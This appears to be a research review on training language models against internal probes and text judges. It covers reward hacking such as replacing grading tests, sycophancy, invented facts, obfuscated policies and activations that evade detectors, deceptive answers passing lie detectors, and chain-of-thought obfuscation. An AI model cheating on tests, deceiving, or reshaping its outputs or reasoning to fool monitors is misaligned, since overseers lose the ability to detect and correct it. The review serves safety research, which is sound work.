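$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k z_{t+k}$$

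If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and three consecutive tokens have scores of 0.2, 1 and 2, the penalty at the first token is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2. Training therefore discourages a token that leads into harmful text even if the token itself seems harmless.

For each method, the researchers chose the point in training with the lowest harmfulness on JailbreakBench, provided that the model kept 95% of its general abilities and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. They did not use the new safe prompts to make this choice. The table below shows the results for Mistral, and its last column gives the AUROC of the probe trained on the original model and reused without changes.

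| Training signal | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, supplied opening | Safe prompts answered | New safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Text judge, DPO | 0.25 | 0.55 | 92% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Text judge, RAFT | 0.27 | 0.74 | 94% | 86% | 0.87 |
| Refitted probe, gradient through score | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Difference of means on the policy | 0.01 | 0.05 | 80% | 72% | 0.84 |
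| Difference of means on a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |

The difference-of-means rewards nearly eliminated harmful answers, even when an attacker supplied the opening, but they also led to more refusals of safe requests. The model trained with the frozen copy barely met the requirement to answer 80% of the prompts used for selection, and it answered only 67% of new ones. A developer who needed a model to answer 80% of such prompts in use would have to reject it.

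The refitted probe may suit that developer better. It reduced harm more than either text method and answered as many safe prompts as the original model. But it didn't bring harmfulness below 0.15 at any strength while staying within the limits on usefulness and refusals, whereas the frozen copy's reward did so across a wide range of settings.

Results on the abliterated Llama followed the same pattern. Harmfulness on ClearHarm fell from 0.72 to 0.52 with DPO and 0.69 with RAFT, the two text methods. It fell further with the internal scores, to 0.30 with the refitted probe, 0.02 with the difference of means on the policy and 0.03 with the difference of means on a frozen copy. The original probe's AUROC was 0.87 with either text method, 0.52 with the gradient through the probe and 0.85 with both difference-of-means rewards. The frozen-copy reward also reduced helpfulness less here, as the model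 still answered 81% of the new safe prompts, compared with 89% before training.

The good balance did not last when training ran much longer. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the frozen-copy reward still kept harmfulness at 0.01, but the models answered harmful requests with long moral lectures or chains of refusal phrases. Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts, and Llama only 58%. A developer watching only the harmfulness score would have missed this deterioration.

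### Does the old detector still work?

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses "monitorability" in a different sense from Fel and colleagues, so its title seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.64 they report for the same method. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitorability, according to how much of the original detector a developer has to replace after training.

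| Level | Detector used after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe on the same layer |
| 4 | A probe on a different layer |
| 5 | A different model that processes the input or output |

The earlier study trained new linear probes and used the best layer. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, about the same as before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. These results show that a simple detector could still find the information, but not that a detector already in use would keep working.

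Fel and colleagues compared two methods in matched runs: passing the gradient through a probe's score, and using the same probe only as a reward. After 50 updates with the gradient method, the original probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a newly fitted probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. With the reward-only method, the original probe stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates with the gradient method on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

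A further experiment isolates the effect of the gradient. The researchers first trained the policy using a difference of means on a frozen copy, then repeated the training with an added loss that passed a gradient through a fixed probe on the policy's own activations. The added loss cut the original probe's AUROC by 0.15, to 0.67, on Mistral and by 0.10, to 0.74, on Llama. This is good evidence that the direct gradient weakens the original probe, though it comes from one run per setting.

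An existing alarm with an AUROC of 0.52 does little better than guessing, even if a new probe could restore performance. To replace it, developers must know that it has failed and need labelled examples to train the new probe. Those examples are fairly easy to collect for harmful content but harder for dishonesty. Even if an alarm's AUROC stays at 0.84, its old cutoff may no longer work.

Prasad and colleagues got a similarly favourable result without the direct gradient. When they used their reward probes to choose among 32 replies, applying the probes to the trained policy's activations instead of the base model's made almost no difference to how often the chosen reply resolved the mistake.

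### Why the frozen copy's success is hard to interpret

The frozen copy received only the prompt and the answer, so its success shows that a simple direction in a middle layer can provide an effective training signal about harmful text. It does not show that the policy's internal state contained information missing from the text.

Reading the policy's own internal features instead of a frozen copy's gave little or no extra benefit. Harmfulness on direct requests was practically the same, and the small differences when an opening was supplied favoured the frozen copy. This is consistent with harmfulness being a property of the text. The result might differ for a trait such as honesty, but Fel and colleagues did not run this comparison for such a trait.

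Which direction the scorer used mattered more than whether it read the policy or its copy. In another test, all the scorers read the frozen copy and used the same training method. With a supplied opening, harmfulness was 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama for the difference of means, but between 0.31 and 0.44 for three other scorers based on probes. The researchers had tuned the settings for the difference of means, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, scorers that read the same text with the same network can produce very different models, so a weak result from one text judge doesn't show the best that text feedback can do.

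The comparison with text feedback changes the training algorithm as well as the scorer. The difference-of-means rewards applied a separate penalty at each token of newly written answers. DPO trained on fixed pairs of whole answers that the original model had written, and RAFT trained only on the best of four answers. If all four were harmful, RAFT trained the model to imitate a harmful answer.

Penalizing individual tokens seems to explain part of the advantage. The value of $\gamma$ controls how far back a harmful passage affects the penalty, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ tokens. In typical runs, harmfulness with a supplied opening was 0.05 to 0.12 when this distance was one or two tokens, and 0.33 to 0.47 when it was 100. The longer distance spreads the penalty over much of the answer, somewhat like grading the answer as a whole, and harmfulness was then much closer to DPO's 0.55 on Mistral and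 0.46 on Llama. A text scorer can also grade individual tokens, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, so this part of the advantage doesn't require an internal score.

The text methods may also not have been at their best. DPO lowered Mistral's harmfulness on ClearHarm from 0.73 to 0.38 in this comparison, but from 0.73 to 0.15 in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which used 750 labelled pairs and trained for about 150 steps instead of 50. Fel and colleagues describe one configuration for each text method, but for the difference of means they tried many reward strengths, sample sizes and values of $\gamma$.

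Each configuration also had only one random seed, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The main gap probably isn't, because on Mistral the frozen-copy reward kept harmfulness between 0.003 and 0.09 at every strength from 0.25 to 4, and the low scores carried over to ClearHarm. The most useful missing experiment would use the StrongREJECT judge's score as the reward in the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, preferably with a judge that scores individual tokens. Any remaining difference would then be due to the scorer.

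### A problem that text judges could not find in the data

Fel and colleagues describe another case in which access to the policy's own computation mattered more. The open model OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during DPO training, meaning it more often changed its answer to a factual question when the user claimed the answer was wrong. Yet a language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones.

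The likely cause is how its developers made the pairs. For most pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and training on the contrast between the two may have passed on this trait even though hardly any individual answers showed it.

Filtering the data with a sycophancy probe helped only slightly, even when it removed 30,000 pairs. The researchers then added a penalty to DPO based on how strongly the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction in its activations. This kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved nearly all of the benchmark gains from the same training data. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but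 a newly fitted probe still separated the examples perfectly.

A frozen copy could not have supplied this penalty, because the penalty measures how the policy being trained uses its own activations. But the experiment tested text judges only on the training data, where the trait was almost invisible. The trait is easy to see in conversation, when the model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The researchers did not test a text reward for keeping correct answers in such conversations, which might have worked as well.

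## Do models learn to satisfy the detector instead of changing their behaviour?

Fel and colleagues trained away harmful answers that no other reward was encouraging. Developers often face a harder case, where part of the reward encourages the behaviour that the detector penalises. For instance, a program that cheats on its tests can receive as much reward as one that works. If penalised, the model may start to work honestly, or it may keep cheating in a form that the detector scores as harmless. Hidden cheating can bring more reward when the honest work is hard.

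### Three tasks with a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested a probe and a text judge under this kind of pressure. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each of their three tasks had a flawed reward.

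| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | A program can replace the tests that grade it |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's suggestion | Agreeing with patients who are wrong |
| Biographies | Number of facts, share of facts that are true, writing quality | Adding many invented facts |

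The model found the loopholes even though no prompt or earlier fine-tuning encouraged it to use them. On the standard coding problems, all ten unmonitored runs ended in cheating. Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds, far more than most studies of this kind.

The probe read the policy's own activations, which changed during training. It used a design from Kramár and colleagues and was trained on examples from outside the three tasks. The judge, Qwen3 235B, was given the answer, a description of the task and a general account of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. Both had cutoffs meant to flag 5% of honest answers. The simplest intervention subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward of every flagged answer.

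On the coding task, models still cheated in most runs, whether they were trained with the judge or the probe. The researchers then closed the loophole and measured how often the trained models solved problems honestly. Models trained with the judge did slightly better than the untrained model, and models trained with the probe did slightly worse. Both did much worse than models trained on the same task without a loophole.

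### Random errors are harder to exploit

A detector's accuracy before training predicted these results poorly. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as the real probe and judge, even where the real detectors had been equally or more accurate before training. Models trained with the simulated monitors were also at least as good at the task.

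The coding reward makes it possible to work out when cheating pays. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, and the penalty is 3. With a monitor of accuracy $a$ whose errors are random, the average reward for cheating is

$$3.5 - 3a$$

When cheating breaks out, the model solves about 35% of the problems it attempts honestly. An honest attempt therefore earns 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points, minus the cost of false alarms:

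$$1.55 - 3(1-a)$$

At 90% accuracy, cheating earns 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25, so honesty pays. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 83%.

This calculation holds only if every cheat is equally likely to be detected. If a real detector regularly misses one kind of cheat, that kind earns the full 3.5 points, and training makes it more common, which lowers the detector's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, the formula predicts that cheating should increase the model's expected reward even against a random monitor, so it is telling that the real detectors did no better than that monitor.

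Wong and colleagues compared four judges that scored about the same on a fixed test before training. The larger, more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training. By the end of training, models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

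A second judge offers only limited protection against a model that has learned to fool the first. In three of the runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in training dropped by 30% to 34% on the same answers. The uncertainty is large (the interval for one of these judges is 14% to 51%), but text judges seem to share weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit by training against any one of them.

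### Different text, or different activations

A probe's score can fall because the model has become honest or because its deception no longer triggers the probe. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that hardcode answers to coding tests, classifies the outcomes of training against a deception detector. The model can end up honest. It can learn an *obfuscated policy*, which writes deceptive text that the detector doesn't flag. Or it can develop *obfuscated activations*, where the text is still deceptive but the model's internal representations have changed so that they no longer trigger the detector.

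Wong and colleagues separated the last two by running the same text through the trained model and the original one and comparing the probe's scores. If the original model's activations score 0.9 and the trained model's score 0.6, the *representation drift* is −0.3. In their probe runs, the model first learned to cheat with text that the probe missed even on the original activations. Drift appeared later, when cheating was already common. A developer who examined only the finished model would find both and might conclude that altered activations had enabled the cheating.

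The two studies disagree about what causes the drift. Taufeeque and colleagues find it with or without a detector penalty and conclude that the penalty itself encourages only obfuscated policies. They also argue on theoretical grounds that this is expected of policy-gradient methods, which use the detector's score only as a reward. Wong and colleagues report instead that an ordinary penalty on the reward is enough to encourage drift.

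Wong and colleagues found more drift when the penalty made up more of the reward, but this is weak evidence because the correlation was only −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Their runs that discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them provide better evidence. Some of those models learned to cheat without any drift, so learning to cheat doesn't by itself shift the activations in this setting. Wong and colleagues also cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who saw models' representations shift when a probe supplied most of the reward.

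Even if the theory is right, models could still learn to satisfy the detector instead of changing their behaviour. The theory rules out only a direct push on the activations, and other weight changes could have side effects that alter the probe's score.

### When honesty emerged

Taufeeque and colleagues did get honest models, under two conditions. The detector penalty had to be large enough, and so did the *KL regularisation*, a second penalty for departing from a reference model's habits. With it, the quantity that training maximises becomes

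$$J = R - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_0$ the reference model, $D_{KL}$ a measure of how differently the two write, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 and departs from the reference model by 1, while an undetected lie earns 2 but needs such unusual wording that it departs by 15. With $\beta$ at 0.01 the lie wins, 1.85 to 0.99. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the honest answer wins, 0.9 to 0.5.

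The method relies on the reference model being fairly honest and rarely writing the kind of text needed to evade the detector. One version of the abstract says that sufficient settings "can" yield honest policies, while the ICML version says they do so "reliably". Both versions limit the claim to tasks prone to reward hacking.

### Strong penalties and screening

In Wong and colleagues' coding task, weak penalties didn't stop the model from cheating. It didn't need to evade a detector that fired rarely or imposed small penalties, so it cheated and took the occasional penalty. To compare designs, the researchers divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps, before cheating had emerged. For example, an average penalty of 0.3 and a remaining reward of 1.5 give a ratio of 0.2.

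Higher ratios correlated with less cheating (−0.65), and this correlation was much stronger than the one with drift. But with the strongest penalty, which grew in proportion to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs degenerated. In these runs, the model stopped solving problems and produced only wrong answers with activations that satisfied the probe. Wong and colleagues count these runs as failures too, because the resulting model is useless.

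*Screening* instead uses the detector to remove flagged answers from the update, so training neither rewards nor penalises them. For example, a group of four answers to a coding problem might contain one cheat that the probe flags, one cheat that it misses, one honest solution and one honest failure. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then rescales the result, but the table leaves out that step.

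| Answer | Reward before the detector | Relative to average, with a penalty of 3 | Relative to average, with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat, flagged | 3.5 | −1.5 | Removed |
| Cheat, missed | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Honest solution | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

The penalty pushes the model away from whatever the probe flagged. Screening removes the flagged answer, so it has no influence on the update, and the probe's score never enters the reward for the remaining answers. This is probably why Wong and colleagues found no representation drift when probes were used for screening, and the probe worked as well as before.

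A cheat that the probe misses still earns as much reward as the honest solution, though, so training makes both more common. Screening protects the probe, but some screened runs still ended in cheating, with text that the probe would have missed from the start. Screening did not help the text judge, which has no activations to protect.

Training the probe on the task itself also partly helped. Wong and colleagues collected examples of cheating from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them and repeated those runs with the same seeds. The model did not cheat in any of the repeated runs, and there was no drift. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed cheating, but drift reached −0.32, about as much as with the original probe. Evidently, a model can be learning to evade a detector while its behaviour looks fine. Running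 the whole training first to build a probe for that exact run would also be too expensive for most developers.

### Redesigned detectors on sycophancy and invented facts

On easier problems, which the untrained model solved 49% of the time instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs cheated, and those that did started about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training changed little, which suggests that the easier problems prevented some cheating rather than merely delaying it.

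Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the detectors' cutoffs to catch more cases, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. For the probe, they used screening instead of penalties. The table shows reward hacking relative to unmonitored training.

| Task | Detector | Simple penalty | After redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
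| Medical chat (sycophancy) | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat (sycophancy) | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies (invented facts) | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies (invented facts) | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

On medical chat, the probe and the judge both reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe but did not fall with the judge. Some sycophancy remained because the model sometimes gave in to patients even before training.

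On biographies, the judge eliminated the excess invented facts, while the probe barely helped. The probe had caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The easier problems and screening slightly worsened the result for this probe, so the recommendations don't apply in every case.

The probe in the biography comparison read a 4-billion-parameter model, while the judge was a far larger network that presumably contains much more information about famous people, so the result doesn't show that text beats internals. Prasad and colleagues got good results on invented facts with probes trained on labels from a model with web search, which suggests that the training labels matter a great deal here. A fair test would train a probe on the judge's own activations, or use a judge the size of the policy. All the study's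 results also come from one small model that answered without written reasoning.

### A lie detector that helps the labellers

A detector can influence training without scoring the policy. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a cheaper arrangement in which a lie detector helps people label preference data. Careful, expensive labellers mark a small part of the data. A probe trained on those labels then checks the rest and sends suspicious answers to the careful labellers. Cheaper labellers, who like a pleasing lie if they don't notice it is a lie, decide the other cases.

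The data contained about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The system's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies any incident. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts the information given to the model, so they don't have to infer the model's beliefs, which can't be observed.

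The probe read a middle layer of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as that model processed answers that had already been written, so it was an outside reader, in the terms used earlier, and received only text. Simulated labellers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. They should prefer a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time, although Cundy and Gleave give the figure as 5%.

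They then trained models on these labels with GRPO and DPO. With GRPO, a reward model trained on the labels scored new answers that the policy generated during training. More than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, compared with 8% when it caught 95%. With DPO, which uses only the fixed pairs, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors and rose gradually as the detector got worse.

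The position of GRPO's threshold is revealing. If the detector caught a random share $p$ of lies, the average lie would be worth

$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

and lying would stop paying once $p$ passed one third. In fact it kept paying until the detector caught about 70%. The likely reason is that the misses weren't random, so the policy could learn which lies escaped, just as in Wong and colleagues' comparison with simulated monitors. DPO sees only one pair per question and has little opportunity to work this out. Its deception rate roughly followed how often the labellers had preferred lies.

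The strength of KL regularisation, $\beta$, also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies at low $\beta$, but the deception rate fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. With a detector that caught about 90%, $\beta$ made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training on fixed data, strong regularisation and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

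Some of these results may not carry over to larger systems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fairly honest to begin with, so staying close to it was useful. Cundy and Gleave add that developers of reasoning models now use ever smaller values of $\beta$, which weakens that constraint. A more capable reward model would also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, and deception generally increased when Cundy and Gleave gave their reward model direct access to the true rewards.

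The most deceptive GRPO policy, which lied in 93% of its answers, kept its scores below the detector's cutoff. More encouragingly, many of those scores were still well above those of truthful answers, so a lower cutoff would have exposed much of the deception, though with more false alarms.

### A low score with two very different models behind it

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether developers can take a fall in the detector's average score during training as a sign of better behaviour. They used a coding task adapted from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The policy, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to write a program that passed one visible test, and hidden tests checked whether the program worked.

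Two of the monitors measured how early in its written reasoning the model settled on a final answer, since a model that cheats tends to settle early. The software cut the reasoning off partway, had the model answer four times from that point, and scored the fraction of those answers that matched its final one. One monitor combined scores from five cut points, and the other used a single cut after the first quarter of the reasoning.

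Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed. At the end, the median score was zero in all six runs. But the share of programs that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one was 9% to 16% in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three, so the score didn't distinguish the two groups. With the single cut, the average score was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

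The researchers also trained three models against an activation probe, and all three cheated on 95% to 97% of problems, about as often as a model with no monitor. The researchers had validated the probe offline at the end of the program's code, but the training software read it at a later token. The score there was practically zero from the first recorded step, so the models had not learned to evade the probe. Someone looking only at the score could not have told whether a model was honest, evasive or unmonitored.

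Three runs per monitor are too few to show which monitor works better, and all of them used weak regularisation, a setting where Taufeeque and colleagues found cheating common. Neither limitation affects the point about low scores. Running the hidden tests exposed the cheating.

### The same problem in written reasoning

Text scorers face a similar problem when the text includes the model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a language model to read a policy's reasoning and penalised plans to exploit the reward. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Zhou and Tao write that the visible evidence disappeared faster than the behaviour. SARA faces the same risk because it also bases part of its reward on the reasoning.

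Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not stop a model from learning to obscure it. Wong and colleagues cite *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that monitors which score only outputs can also have this effect. This could plausibly happen in two ways. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to keep something out of its answers may start to keep it out of its reasoning. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to answers that score well, training will reinforce both. Zhou and Tao mention further work in which the effect spread from one task to others.

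This complicates the advice to train on outputs and keep everything else for monitoring, but the advice is still useful because an indirect effect may well be smaller than a direct one. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training written reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal, and that they publish tests of how well reasoning can be monitored.

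Developers have also trained on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the training signal. OpenAI used an affected grader in 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

A general test of monitorability might not reveal that a model has learned to stop mentioning misaligned goals. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical model that mentions such goals in a tiny share of episodes and gets a lower reward only in those episodes. The model could learn to omit only those mentions, and its overall monitorability score would stay the same. The review presents this as a possibility, and OpenAI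 staff told Redwood they thought it unlikely.

### Should developers train on interpretability at all?

Mowshowitz (2025) called training an AI with interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, not on their analysis of how the model produced it, because they need that analysis to detect misbehaviour. In his view, training on the analysis teaches the model to defeat it, so developers cannot see what the model is doing when they most need to. Yudkowsky had described this mechanism in 2022, writing that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

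The dispute resumed in 2026 after Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, set out a plan called intentional design. The plan is to use these tools to predict what a model would learn from each piece of training data, and then intervene so that it learns something else. Goodfire says it isn't committed to any one technique.

Nanda (2026), one of the researchers behind the three-task study, argues that training with model internals is reasonable to research, because every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want and models can exploit a reward based on behaviour too. Experiments can show whether internal signals fail sooner and whether their failure ruins other tools. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively takes a similar view of stand-ins for good behaviour in general, accepting that they can help produce good behaviour but also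 partly select for hidden misbehaviour.

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) sides with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky on language models, unless interpretability someday becomes so thorough that no problematic thoughts can escape detection. But Byrnes defends a version of this training modelled on the brain. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to something inside its own model of the world. Byrnes argues that this doesn't corrupt the beliefs, because they are stored separately from desires and are learned through prediction, while reward changes desires. A detector that reads beliefs and feeds into reward would therefore create no direct pressure to distort what it reads.

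The defence doesn't apply to language models, because the same weights do both jobs. Byrnes later added a correction that weakens it even for brain-like systems. If such a system already has a deceptive plan that the detector doesn't flag, and tries it by chance, the reward will make it repeat the plan. This behaviour is close to the obfuscated policy in Taufeeque and colleagues' taxonomy, which also arises without direct pressure on the activations.

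Much of the remaining disagreement is about held-out detectors, those not used in training. Training against one detector is less dangerous if a held-out one can still catch what the first now misses. Critics worry that commercial pressure would lead developers to train against their detectors one by one, and that any still held out may miss the same things. In both studies that fitted new probes after training directly against a probe, the new probes could still read the models. But in Wong and colleagues' study, three held-out judges lost most of the accuracy that the judge used in training lost, so a held-out detector of the same type may be a poor safeguard. Hidden tests of behaviour, like those Zhou and Tao ran, avoid this problem where they exist, but nobody has an equivalent test for a question such as whether a model believes its own answer.
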